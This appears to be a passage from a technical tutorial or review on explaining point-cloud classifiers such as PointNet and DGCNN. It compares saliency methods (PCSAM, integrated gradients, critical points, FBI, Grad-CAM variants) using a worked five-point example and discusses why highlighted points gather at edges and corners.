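The third step is to rescale the distance. Zheng and colleagues replace r by ρ = r^(−α), with α greater than zero, and the chain rule gives

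∂L/∂ρ = −(1/α) · (∂L/∂r) · r^(1+α)

The factor 1/α is the same for every point and doesn't affect the ranking, so the fourth step is to drop it. This leaves the PCSAM score:

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r^(1+α)

Zheng and colleagues set α to 1, so a point's score is its inward derivative times the square of its distance from the centre. They say only that α gives the method flexibility and that the best value depends on the problem. On ModelNet40, they found that 1 was a good setting for PointNet, because deleting the top-ranked points raised the loss slightly less when α was larger.

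The meaning of α is easier to see from values that the derivation excludes. At α = −1 the score is −∂L/∂r, the rise in the loss per unit of movement inward. At α = 0 it is −(∂L/∂r) · r, which multiplies that rate by the full distance to the centre. This product is the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when the point moves to the centre, which is what we originally wanted to know. At α = 1 the score is that estimate multiplied by the distance again.

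The removal argument doesn't justify the extra factor. Zheng and colleagues justify it by treating a step in r as equivalent to a step in ρ, ignoring a positive factor, αr^(−(1+α)). But this factor differs from point to point, so ignoring it changes the ranking. If two points have the same inward derivative and one is twice as far from the centre as the other, the farther one scores twice as much at α = 0 and four times as much at α = 1.

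### PCSAM on the five points

In the example, the loss is minus the class score. The x coordinates are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, so their median is 0.2. The median of the y coordinates is 0.1, so the centre is (0.2, 0.1). A is at (0.8, −0.1) relative to the centre and has a loss gradient of (−3, 0), so its score at α = 0 is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. D is at (0, −0.9) relative to the centre and has a loss gradient of (0, 1), so its score is 0.9.

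| Point | Distance to centre | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Actual rise in loss when moved to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 2.4 | 1.93 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PCSAM ranks A well above D, although moving D to the centre has more than twice the effect of moving A there. In this example, moving a point to the centre has exactly the same effect as deleting it, because a point at (0.2, 0.1) adds nothing to what the remaining points already supply. The misranking therefore doesn't come from moving points instead of deleting them.

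The error comes from using a single derivative for the whole move to the centre. As A moves inward, the score falls at the rate the gradient predicts for only the first eighth of the way. At that point A's x coordinate has dropped to 0.9 and B takes over the channel, so the rest of A's move doesn't lower the score any further. No other point takes over D's channel, so D's estimate of 0.9 is close to the true drop of 0.8. It is slightly too high because D's channel reaches zero just before D reaches the centre.

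A's score makes more sense as a measure of the region around A. Removing A and B together makes a difference of 2.4, which is exactly the score PCSAM gives A alone. The match is exact only because the centre happens to have the same x coordinate as D, the point that supplies the channel's value once A and B are gone. But in any cloud, the estimate ignores other points that could take the removed point's place, so a point's score can be closer to the value of a whole cluster of similar points than to the value of that point alone.

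### Removing points in rounds

Zheng and colleagues noticed that scoring all points at once ignores the dependencies between them, and so they also wrote an iterative version. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient for the points that remain, and the median centre of those points.
2. Compute every remaining point's score from these.
3. Delete the highest-scoring points and start again.

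They delete five points per round, so removing 200 points takes 40 backward passes. They found that a single round works well enough for removing the lowest-scoring points.

In the five-point example, the iterative version, with one deletion per round, deletes A first. B then supplies the most heavily weighted channel and gets a gradient of (3, 0). The new centre is (0.15, 0.1), so B's score at α = 0 rises from 0 to 2.25, while D's stays at 0.9. The second round therefore deletes B. Together, the two deletions lower the class score by 2.4, more than any other pair would, even though the first-round scores rank single points in the wrong order.

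Zheng and colleagues define "high-drop" as deleting the points with the highest scores and "low-drop" as deleting those with the lowest. Their pseudocode reverses the two in both the earlier and published versions, so reimplementations should follow the paper's text instead.

### Integrated gradients

PCSAM's error on A occurs because it uses the gradient at only one place. A flat region causes the opposite error. Suppose a channel rises from 0 to 0.9 as a point moves outward from the centre, then stays at 0.9. A point in the flat part has a zero gradient even if no other point could replace it, an effect known as saturation. Integrated gradients, which researchers developed for images and other inputs, avoid this by adding up gradients along a path.

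The method needs a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of whatever the network responds to. Every coordinate moves in a straight line from its baseline value x′ to its real value x. With t as the fraction of the way covered, the score of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, as *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) describes. Each step needs its own backward pass. For PointNet, Levi and Gilboa measured 40 milliseconds per cloud for the sum and 6 for the plain gradient.

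The scores of all coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Since each coordinate's score is a share of this total, adding a point's three scores is a natural way to get one score for the point, and the sum doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

The hard part is choosing a baseline. For photographs, the common choice is a black image, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) recommends a baseline with a class score near zero. A point cloud has no equivalent of black, because a point with a coordinate of zero isn't missing. It lies on a plane through the origin, which is usually in the middle of the object.

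A cloud with all its points at the origin isn't neutral either, since Li and colleagues' PointNet gave it a 99.2% probability of being a guitar. If we use this cloud as the baseline to explain that network's "guitar" probability for a real guitar, then by completeness the scores of all 1,024 points add up to at most 0.008, however clearly the object is a guitar.

The baseline also affects which points can score highly. The formula multiplies the summed gradients by the distance from the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that this gives more weight to inputs far from the baseline. Inputs close to it hardly appear on the map. PCSAM at α = 0 contains the same factor. Integrated gradients reduce to it if the baseline puts every point at the centre, the score is minus the loss, and we use only the gradient at the end of the path.

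In the five-point example, a baseline with every point at (0.2, 0.1) gives A a score of 2.4, D 0.8 and the other points zero. These add up to 3.2, which is the network's score of 3.8 for the real cloud minus its 0.6 for the baseline. D's score now equals the drop in the network's score when D is removed, because the summed gradients include the part of the path where D's channel is zero. A's score is as wrong as before. All the points move outward together, so A stays ahead of B throughout and B gets nothing. If A moved alone while the other points kept their real positions, the method would give it 0.3, which is the drop when A is removed.

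A different baseline can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the baseline places A at the origin and B at (0.5, 0.1), and leaves the other points in their real positions. B then supplies the channel's value for the first five sixths of the path and scores 1.0, while A scores 0.5. B scores higher even though its plain gradient is zero and removing it alone changes nothing.

Image researchers have tried blurred images, random noise and averages over several baselines, and *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on which is best. Random baselines raise an additional problem for point clouds because the points have no order. Nothing determines which random point each real point starts from, and different pairings can change the scores. Placing all the baseline points in one spot avoids this. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to laser scans of road scenes,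 leaves the choice of base point to the user.

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, measured how integrated gradients are distributed over PointNet's points. On average, 397.2 points per cloud had positive scores. The Gini coefficient of the scores' absolute values was 0.91, where 0 means all points have equal shares and values near 1 mean a few points have nearly everything. If 429 critical points shared the total equally and the others had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.58, so the scores must be concentrated on far fewer points than the critical set contains. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, 718.5 points had positive scores and the coefficient fell to 0.53, which suggests that much of the concentration comes from the pooling step.

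### Guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy. Guided backpropagation reduces the noise by changing the backward pass at every ReLU. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input on the forward pass was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero wherever the gradient itself is negative.

In *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020) applied this rule, plain gradients and integrated gradients to 3D data. Their point cloud network was PointNet++, which applies small PointNets to neighbourhoods and then to groups of neighbourhoods. They found the guided maps more uniform than the plain ones, with high scores on distinctive parts such as a television's stand or a bathtub's tap. They judged integrated gradients the clearest of the three, with edges and corners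 standing out. They made these judgements by eye and did not test whether the maps were faithful. The only baseline they specified is an empty grid of voxels (small cubes that divide the space), which suits the voxel network they also studied but has no direct counterpart in a cloud of 1,024 points.

Guided backpropagation changes nothing in the five-point example, because the head has no negative weights. If the second channel's weight were −2 instead, C would count against the class and its plain gradient would be (0, −2). The guided rule would stop this negative gradient at the channel's ReLU and set C's gradient to zero, although deleting C would raise the class score by 1.8. A guided map can therefore leave out evidence against the label. Its values are no longer derivatives of the class score, so they don't measure how much the score would change if a point moved.

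Tan and Kotthaus compared the three methods with a search that moved only the top-ranked point until PointNet changed the object's label. The search succeeded for 98.7% of objects with integrated gradients, 83.4% with guided backpropagation and 82.5% with plain gradients. This is some evidence for integrated gradients, but it is indirect, because the label may change due to the gap the point leaves or the position it moves to, and other points could have moved to the same position.

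### Using the second-largest value

All the methods so far follow the gradient back to the coordinates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, stop at the pooling step, where the effect of a deletion is easy to work out. If a point supplies channel k and we delete it, the pooled value falls from the largest value in that channel, uₖ, to the second largest, vₖ. Multiplying each fall by the derivative of the true class's output gives the point's score:

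I = Σₖ (∂F/∂uₖ) · (uₖ − vₖ)

The sum runs over the channels that the point supplies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this the class-dependent importance. It accounts for both the head, which the critical set leaves out, and substitutes, which PCSAM leaves out.

In the five-point example, A gets 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 and D gets 1 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.8. C gets zero because its channel has no weight, and B and E get zero because they supply no channel. Each score is exactly how much F falls when that point is deleted. With PointNet's actual head, which has hidden layers, the score is only an estimate, because the derivatives ∂F/∂uₖ change as the pooled values fall.

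Without T-Nets, we can avoid even this approximation. The largest and second-largest values in each channel determine the exact global feature after any single deletion, so we can feed that feature to the head and get the true score. Only the critical points need this calculation. For an average of 429 critical points, it takes about twice as much arithmetic as one ordinary run of PointNet, because running the head takes little arithmetic compared with computing features for 1,024 points.

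Even if we know exactly how much the class score falls when each point is deleted alone, we still don't know which group of points to delete. Zhang, Yang and colleagues delete the most important point, recompute the scores of the remaining points and repeat. In the five-point example, this removes D and then A, which lowers the class score by 1.1. Iterative PCSAM uses inaccurate scores, but it removes A and then B, which lowers the class score by 2.4.

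## What changes in DGCNN and other networks that mix neighbouring points?

In a PointNet without T-Nets, each feature vector depends on only one point. If max pooling takes a channel's value from that vector, we can colour the point and know that the value came from there. In DGCNN, each feature vector is still attached to one point but also contains information from other points, so the coloured point may not be where the evidence came from.

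### Critical features

A single EdgeConv channel on the five-point example shows the problem. Each point has two neighbours, itself and the nearest other point, with θ = (1, 0) and φ = (1, 0.5). The EdgeConv formula then reduces to the neighbour's x coordinate plus half the point's own y coordinate. A gets 1 from its own x coordinate. B's nearest neighbour is A, so B gets 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, the largest value of the five. A map of critical points colours B and leaves A blank, although A's x coordinate supplies 1.00 of the 1.05.

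The gradient shows correctly where the evidence is. Moving A to the right raises the channel by 1 per unit of distance. B's gradient is (0, 0.5), because B affects the channel only through its y coordinate.

Max pooling in DGCNN therefore selects critical features rather than critical points. Theorem 2 still holds for the features, since every maximum would stay the same if we kept the winning vectors unchanged and pooled only those. It doesn't hold for the points, because deleting the uncoloured points and rerunning the network gives the remaining points new neighbours and so new features.

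When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted points from clouds of 1,024, DGCNN still worked reasonably well with half of them, but its accuracy fell sharply below 512 points. This is probably because a point's 20 neighbours cover a larger area when the cloud is sparser. If DGCNN's critical set is about as large as PointNet's (429 points on average), a cloud of only those points may be too sparse for the network.

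### How far a feature reaches

After the first EdgeConv layer, a point's features depend on its 20 neighbours. After the second, they also depend on the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. The table gives two rough estimates of how many of the 1,024 points can affect one feature vector.

| EdgeConv layers | Fixed graph on a flat, even surface | Rebuilt graph, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
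| 2 | 80 | 400 |
| 3 | 180 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 320 | 1,024 |

With a fixed graph, each layer adds the same amount to the radius of the disc of points, so the number of points in it grows with the square of the number of layers. The upper limit on that number assumes that no two neighbourhoods overlap, so it grows 20-fold with each layer.

The standard DGCNN probably lies between the two columns. Its neighbourhoods in feature space also overlap, but they can link opposite corners of a table. Wang and colleagues describe its reach as sparse but spanning the whole cloud. A feature at one table leg might depend on points in all four legs and on few of the points in between.

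Some points within a feature's reach have no effect on it, because each channel keeps only the largest value among the neighbours. The final vector also combines features from different layers. Those from the first EdgeConv layer depend on a small patch, while those from the fourth, which make up half of the total, may depend on much of the object. A single coloured point can't show either area.

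### What the gradient misses

Backpropagation follows the features through every EdgeConv layer to the coordinates, so it credits A in the example above. But the gradient treats each point's list of neighbours as fixed. A tiny move usually leaves that list unchanged, and a slightly larger one swaps a neighbour and can make the features jump.

That matters most when we use the gradient to estimate the effect of deleting a point. Each point appears in 20 neighbour lists on average, so if we delete it, about 20 others get a new neighbour in the first layer, and the later graphs also change. Because this changes the remaining points' features, the second-largest value in each channel no longer gives the exact effect of a deletion. To get exact scores, we have to run the network separately for every point.

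Moving points to the centre, PCSAM's substitute for deleting them, also becomes less convincing. If we move 100 points there, they become one another's neighbours and replace the real neighbours in the neighbour lists of nearby points.

The DGCNN that Li and colleagues tested uses both max pooling and average pooling, with 1,024 channels each. The average depends on all the vectors, so the winning vectors alone no longer determine the output. For example, a heap of 100 points at the centre counts 100 times in the average. The average also gives nearly every point some gradient, because the derivative of each channel's average with respect to each point's value is 1/1,024.

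Levi and Gilboa show the result on an aeroplane. DGCNN's gradients are low at the base of the wing, where PointNet's are zero. Along the wing's edge, DGCNN's gradients still change abruptly from point to point, as PointNet's do.

### Scoring a point by its feature vector

Levi and Gilboa avoid both the gradient and the pooling step. Their score, Feature Based Interpretability or FBI, uses the feature vector that each point has just before pooling. With zᵢₖ as the value of channel k at point i, the score is

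FBI(i) = Σₖ |zᵢₖ|

A point with large features could supply many channels even if another point happens to have a larger value in each of them, so FBI estimates a point's potential contribution.

Levi and Gilboa (2023) had already used the same formula in *Critical Points ++*, which proposed two scores. The "discrete" score is the channel count that Dovrat and colleagues tested, and the "soft" score is the sum above. Li and colleagues describe Critical Points++ as an average instead, which gives the same ranking because every point's sum is divided by the same number of channels.

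The sum needs one forward pass and no backward pass. Levi and Gilboa report 0.003 milliseconds per cloud on all four networks they timed, presumably excluding the forward pass. The sum also ranks all the points. On a cup, for example, FBI gives the handle high scores, and the scores vary gradually over the rest of the surface.

Levi and Gilboa prove that a critical-point map can't be smooth in this way. If the cloud has more points than the network has channels, some points are critical and some aren't, so somewhere on the object a point with a score of 1 has a neighbour with a score of 0. If neighbours are at most h apart, the score changes there at a rate of at least 1/h, and denser sampling makes the jump steeper. In a PointNet without T-Nets, FBI is a fixed, continuous function of position, so adding points doesn't change the scores of existing ones, but in DGCNN it can, because the new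 points become neighbours of the existing ones.

A smooth map isn't necessarily faithful, though. Adjacent points in DGCNN share most of their neighbours and tend to get similar features for that reason alone. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiability and Predictability*, treat smoothness as a property of the network. They add as much random noise to each point as they can without changing a chosen layer's features by more than a small amount. Points that tolerate little noise are important to that layer. They define "neighbourhood inconsistency" as the gap between the most and least important points in a small neighbourhood, averaged over the cloud. They found that the gap shrank when a network combined features from neighbourhoods of several sizes. So if FBI looks smoother on one network than on another, the network's design may be the reason.

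### What large features mean

Levi and Gilboa originally designed Critical Points++ to make classifiers more robust. They noticed that stray points often became critical. In ModelNet-C, a version of ModelNet40 with added strays, missing parts and other damage, the corrupted regions often had the highest scores. So they removed the top-scoring points and classified the object from the rest, using a DGCNN trained to accept clouds of different sizes. This reduced the average error on damaged clouds by 31% relative to an ordinary DGCNN, but also lowered accuracy on clean clouds from 92.6% to 91.6%. The revised version of the paper, *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2024), is named after this application.

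A high score therefore marks a point that the network responds to strongly, which could be the tip of a wing or a stray point beside it. On the damaged clouds, ignoring the highest-scoring points was often the better way to find the right label.

Like the critical set, FBI doesn't use the classifier head, so it doesn't depend on the class. The five-point example shows this with the original three channels and no EdgeConv layer. The fourth column is for a method described below.

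| Point | Channels won | FBI | Tayyub and colleagues | Drop in class score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |

FBI corrects the critical set's treatment of B by scoring it as high as A. But C also scores 1.0, even though its channel has zero weight in the head.

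The size of a channel is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply a channel by 10 before pooling and divide its weight in the head by 10, the network returns the same class scores for every cloud, but the channel counts ten times as much in FBI. In the example, doing this to the second channel would raise C's score to 10. Layers that standardize the features during training limit differences in size between channels, but they don't make a channel's size reflect its importance for a class.

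DGCNN's layers use LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Because FBI takes absolute values, a clearly negative feature raises the score even though it will rarely be selected as a maximum. Levi and Gilboa also tried other ways of measuring the length of the feature vector. In their deletion test, the plain sum worked best for PointNet, while DGCNN did better with measures that give more weight to the largest features. They kept the sum for simplicity.

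### Putting the class back in

Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn (2022), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, weight each channel by its effect on a chosen class. They adapted the idea from Grad-CAM, a method for image networks. For a feature layer with n′ points, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every feature at every point.
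2. Average the derivatives over the points, which gives one weight αₖ per channel.
3. Score each point by ReLU(Σₖ αₖ zᵢₖ).

If the layer feeds into max pooling, the derivative in each channel is zero except at the point with the largest value. Averaging then gives αₖ = (∂F/∂uₖ)/n′, where uₖ is the pooled value as before. The method therefore weights each channel by the head's sensitivity to it and applies these weights to all the points, including those whose values max pooling discarded. In the example, the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.2. A scores 0.60, B scores 0.54 because its value in the first channel is high, and C scores zero.

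The method still ranks B above D, even though removing D lowers the class score most. It doesn't account for substitutes, and neither does FBI. The ReLU in the last step also removes all evidence against the class.

To check that the maps depend on the class, Tayyub and colleagues placed two objects, such as an aeroplane and a car, side by side in one cloud and showed people the map for one class. With their method, 72% of participants picked the correct object, compared with 51% for plain gradients and 44% for PCSAM. Guessing would give about 50%. Participants had to say which object showed a better separation of its parts, which is a rather indirect way to ask which one the map highlights.

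In PointNet and DGCNN, the feature layer has as many vectors as the cloud has points, so Tayyub and colleagues assign each vector's score to its point. For DGCNN this repeats the mistake of critical-point maps, because the score belongs to a critical feature that may contain information from other points. In one of their examples, a network must distinguish a metal flange with eight holes from one with four. DGCNN's maps consistently highlighted only five of the eight holes. Tayyub and colleagues find this sensible, since five holes are enough to rule out the four-hole flange. But a feature at one hole may already contain information from the others, so we can't conclude that the network didn't use the remaining three.

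### When there are fewer features than points

PointNet++ reduces the number of points in stages. It first selects 512 of the 1,024 points by farthest point sampling and computes one vector for the neighbourhood of each. It then repeats this with 128 points, and a final stage combines their vectors into one global feature. PointMLP, a deeper network, goes down to 64 points. A score computed at such a layer exists only for the selected points, so mapping the full cloud requires assigning values to the others.

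Li and colleagues fill the gaps by interpolation. Each input point gets a weighted average of the scores of the three nearest surviving points, with one divided by the distance as the weight. Suppose these three have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 and lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The weights are 10, 5 and 5, and the point's score is

(10 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0) / 20 = 0.525

For PointMLP, 64 scores then determine the colours of 1,024 points, so any detail finer than the spacing of the 64 points comes from the averaging. Distance is also unreliable on thin objects, where a point on the underside of a table top may get its score from points on the upper side. Gradients with respect to the coordinates don't need this averaging, because backpropagation continues through the thinning layers to the input.

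Tayyub and colleagues run the network repeatedly instead of interpolating. They score the surviving points, move them to the centre of the cloud, and run the network again to score a different group. They repeat this until every point has a score, then join the partial maps. They call the result an exact estimate for each point, but the scores from each run apply to a different cloud. By the last run, most of the object's points are at the centre, and the network may no longer classify the cloud as the same object.

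They then refine the map for every network, whether or not it thins out the points. They repeatedly remove the lowest-scoring points, compute a new full map, and keep the weighted maximum of each point's scores over all rounds. On a table, PointNet's first map highlighted one leg, but after they removed 75% of the points, the map highlighted all four. This refinement may reveal substitutes that the first map missed, but it also mixes the explanation of the original prediction with explanations of predictions for sparser clouds.

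Transformers mix points even more thoroughly. In an attention layer, each vector becomes a weighted average over the vectors of all the others, so a single layer can combine information from the whole object. PCT (Point Cloud Transformer) applies attention to 256 points in the version Li and colleagues tested. MaskPoint groups the cloud into 64 patches. In addition to its pooled features, it has a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. A map built from the patch vectors can't assign the class token's information to any place on the object.

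### Why Critical Points++ fails on PointNet++

Critical Points++ works on PointNet partly because many of PointNet's features are zero. Li and colleagues measured the share of exact zeros in eight networks, at the layer they chose for their own method.

| Network | Points at the layer | Channels | Features equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 1,024 | 1,024 | 62.30% |
| CurveNet | 1,024 | 128 | 60.19% |
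| GDANet | 1,024 | 512 | 53.94% |
| PointMLP | 64 | 1,024 | 24.24% |
| PointNet++ | 512 | 128 | 2.31% |
| DGCNN | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.00% |
| MaskPoint | 64 | 384 | 0.00% |
| PCT | 256 | 1,024 | 0.00% |

In PointNet, a point to which few channels respond has a low feature sum, and this sum separates the points well. In PointNet++, the points with larger features were not those that should have been critical. When Li and colleagues deleted the points that Critical Points++ ranked lowest, accuracy dropped quickly, so the score had ranked important points at the bottom. They attribute this to each point's features being mixed with its neighbours'. Max pooling within a neighbourhood does leave fewer zeros, since a channel stays at zero only if it is zero at every point in the neighbourhood.

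The table doesn't fully support this explanation. CurveNet, which groups points along curves, and GDANet, which treats contours and flat areas separately, also combine neighbouring points, yet more than half of their features are zero. DGCNN has no zeros because it uses LeakyReLU, which outputs zero only when its input is exactly zero. And Levi and Gilboa got useful rankings from FBI on DGCNN.

The choice of layer may matter more. Li and colleagues measured DGCNN just before its final pooling, where FBI is meant to be used, but they measured PointNet++ after the first of its three stages. If they also computed Critical Points++ after that first stage, a large feature still had to pass through two more stages before it could affect the global feature. They preferred layers with more than 256 points, because deeper layers have fewer points and mix them more. This ruled out the later stages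 of PointNet++, whose features are closer to the network's output.

Their method, InfoCons, learns which features it can replace with noise while keeping the prediction. The noise has the same average and spread as the real features, so that weakening one point's vector roughly preserves its information about neighbouring points. Even so, on some objects classified by PCT, none of the settings they show produced a coherent part.

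*Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) uses black-box explanations for point cloud video networks instead. These explanations come from altering the input and comparing the outputs, which doesn't require matching features to points.

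## Why do the highlighted points gather on outer surfaces, edges and corners?

Maps from different methods tend to highlight the same kinds of places, such as wing tips, the corners of table tops and the ends of chair legs. This is partly due to the scoring formulas, which can favour such places on any network, and partly due to the networks themselves. The two causes are hard to separate because they often produce the same highlights.

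### The pattern

Gupta and colleagues found that edges and corners stood out in integrated-gradient maps of PointNet++. They also found larger plain gradients there than on flat surfaces, although these gradients varied a good deal from point to point.

Critical points followed a similar pattern in *Local-Area-Learning Network*, which picks them with a small PointNet of 256 pooled channels. On an aeroplane, they lay on the wing tips, the turbines and the fuselage, but not on the flat parts of the wings. On a chair and a table, they followed the outlines of the seat and table top and marked the ends of the legs. The average object had 157 critical points, or 15% of its cloud, compared with 42% for the standard PointNet. The standard network's larger critical sets may make the outline harder to see.

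The points PCSAM highlights also form clusters. Zheng and colleagues report that the points deleted by their iterative version are always clustered, for example at the base of a lamp. Li and colleagues examined PCSAM's top 200 points on four networks with very different designs and found similar clusters at the corners of the object in all four. We can learn little about any one network from a map that looks the same for every network, and Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to PCSAM's formula.

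### The distance factor

PCSAM multiplies a point's inward derivative by r^(1+α), where r is the point's distance from the centre. At the standard setting of α = 1, the factor is r². The table compares two points with the same inward derivative, at distances of 1.0 and 0.3 from the centre.

| Score | Power of r | Outer point's score divided by inner point's |
|---|---|---|
| PCSAM, α = −1 | 0 | 1 |
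| PCSAM, α = 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| PCSAM, α = 1 (standard) | 2 | 11 |
| PCSAM, α = 2 | 3 | 37 |

On a cube, this can produce a map of edges and corners. If the cube is 2 units wide, the middle of each face is 1 unit from the centre, the middle of each edge is √2 units away and each corner is √3 units away. Even if the network responds equally to an inward move of any point, the standard PCSAM scores at these positions are still in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so the corners stand out most and the flat faces least. On a ball, every surface point is equally far from the centre, so the factor doesn't change their relative scores.

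On some objects, the definition of the centre makes flat areas score even lower. The centre's height is the median height of all the points, so if more than half of a table's points lie on its thin top, the centre's height falls within the top. The middle of the table top is then almost at the centre, and at α = 1 its score is close to zero even if its derivative is large.

Integrated gradients have the same bias if the baseline puts every point at the origin, though the scores then scale with distance only to the first power. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline similarly fail to highlight black pixels in photographs. It proposes averaging over many baselines from the dataset instead.

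*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends a baseline from which all features differ by similar amounts. For a point cloud, we could move every point inward by the same short distance instead of moving them all to one spot. To first order, each point's score would be its inward derivative times that distance, which gives the same ranking as PCSAM at α = −1.

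The distance factor can't explain everything, because a point with zero gradient still scores zero when multiplied by r². In a PointNet without T-Nets, only critical points can have a gradient, so α only changes the order of points that max pooling has already selected. The factor has more influence in DGCNN, where nearly every point has some gradient. Gupta and colleagues' plain gradients were larger at edges and corners even without a distance factor.

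### Is the centre uninformative?

A point's PCSAM score depends on its distance from the centre because Zheng and colleagues move the point there instead of deleting it. To support this substitution, they report that PointNet gave both versions of a cloud the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

That figure is weak evidence when deletion seldom changes the label. On ModelNet40, PointNet's accuracy stayed between 87% and 89% as Zheng and colleagues deleted up to 200 random points. If deleting 100 random points changed the label for 3% of objects, a move that never changed any label would agree with deletion in 97% of pairs, however differently it affected the class scores. The check is harder when PCSAM picks the points, because deleting high-scoring points changes more labels. PointNet passed that version too, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many labels changed, so we can't tell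 how much harder it was.

When all the cloud's points were collapsed to the origin, PointNet labelled it a guitar with 99.2% certainty. This seems to contradict the idea that the centre is uninformative.

But in the collapsed cloud, the origin supplies all 1,024 pooled values because there are no points anywhere else. PCSAM assumes a different situation, in which one point of a chair, for example, moves to the centre while the rest stay in place. The moved point then supplies only the channels in which its value is higher than that of every remaining point, and there may be few such channels or none.

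If no channel takes its maximum from a point moved to the centre, the centre lies inside the upper-bound shape of the remaining points, and moving a point there has exactly the same effect as deleting it in a PointNet without T-Nets. Zheng and colleagues don't report checking this. Hollow objects such as cups and bathtubs are the most likely to fail the check because they have no points near the middle, so a channel that responds to that region would take its value from the moved point.

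PCSAM also doesn't use the collapsed cloud to calculate a point's score. It takes the derivative at the point's real position and uses the centre only to get a direction and a distance. The guitar result therefore doesn't explain why PCSAM's points gather at corners, but the distance factor might.

It is a bigger problem for integrated gradients, because a collapsed baseline is an actual input to the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. For the label "chair", the collapsed cloud meets the first condition, since all the classes other than "guitar" share the remaining 0.8%. It fails the second because the network labels it a guitar, so the attributions explain the difference between the chair and that input.

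*Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (Tan, 2025) proposes a baseline that makes the network's output as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy, and tests it on images. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The output for the collapsed cloud has at most 2% of the maximum entropy for 40 classes, so by this standard the collapsed cloud is close to the worst possible baseline.

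### Why PCSAM's points form clusters

The distance factor explains why PCSAM favours distant points, but not why it also highlights their neighbours to form a cluster. Deleting points in rounds makes such clusters likely, as with A and then B in the five-point example. Once the outermost point of a wing is deleted, the next one in takes over its channels, so the cluster grows inward from the tip.

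Zheng and colleagues' clusters come from the iterative version. Li and colleagues also used this version, with 20 rounds of 10 points, when they compared PCSAM with other methods. Clusters could grow in the same way at α = −1, where distance plays no part.

A cluster can still be a good guide to which group of points matters, even though it shows little about any single point in it. Neighbouring points can replace one another, so deleting scattered points often changes little, while deleting a whole tip leaves no nearby points to replace the lost ones.

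### Why max pooling favours tips and corners

The network can produce the same pattern even without the formula. If a channel's value rises steadily in one direction, say to the right, the point farthest to the right always has the highest value and wins the channel. A point in the middle of a flat face can at best tie with the rest of the face, and only when the channel's direction is exactly perpendicular to that face.

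More generally, each channel of this kind reaches its maximum at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In the five-point example, the hull is a triangle whose corners, A, C and D, are the three critical points. B and E lie on its sides.

On a cube, the few points closest to the eight corners would supply the maximum values for most channels if the channels pointed in many different directions. The global feature would record how far the object extends in each direction, which roughly describes its outline. The rest of each flat face would add nothing, because the points near its corners already determine how far it extends.

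PointNet's real channels are more complicated because each one is computed by five layers. Qi and colleagues' plots show channels with high values in regions scattered through space, so a point in the middle of an object can also have the highest value in a channel.

Tayyub and colleagues' maps also suggest that networks respond to more than how far an object extends. These maps weight features by their effect on the class and don't multiply by distance. They highlight wing tips and table corners, and also the edges of holes, which lie inside the convex hull. Tayyub and colleagues think flat surfaces score low because they have too little geometric detail to tell classes apart. A small flat patch could belong to a table, a desk or a wardrobe.

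DGCNN can detect edges more directly because it receives the offsets between neighbouring points. Suppose an EdgeConv channel returns the largest rightward offset from a point to any of its neighbours. The channel is positive in the middle of a flat seat, where some neighbours lie to the right, and zero on the seat's right-hand edge, where none do. Later layers can turn this difference into a strong response at the edge.

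Like average pooling, median and sum pooling spread integrated-gradient scores more evenly than max pooling does. Tan's dissertation reports Gini coefficients of 0.57 for median pooling and 0.49 for sum pooling, compared with 0.91 for max pooling. The coefficient doesn't measure where on the object the high scores are.

### Does PointNet learn outlines?

In *Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?*, Tan (2025) reports that networks built like PointNet learn the contours of objects in their intermediate layers. Tan infers this by comparing those layers' activations for real and synthetic clouds, using a measure called latent activation discrepancy. Tan presents the finding as evidence against the view that these networks base their decisions on critical points.

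Tan also uses the finding to improve activation maximization, which searches for an input that activates a class as strongly as possible. The new version, Latent AM, needs only the classifier, and Tan reports much better results than with earlier methods that also work without a separate generative model. This fits the idea that the intermediate layers contain useful information about shape, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses contours to make its decisions.

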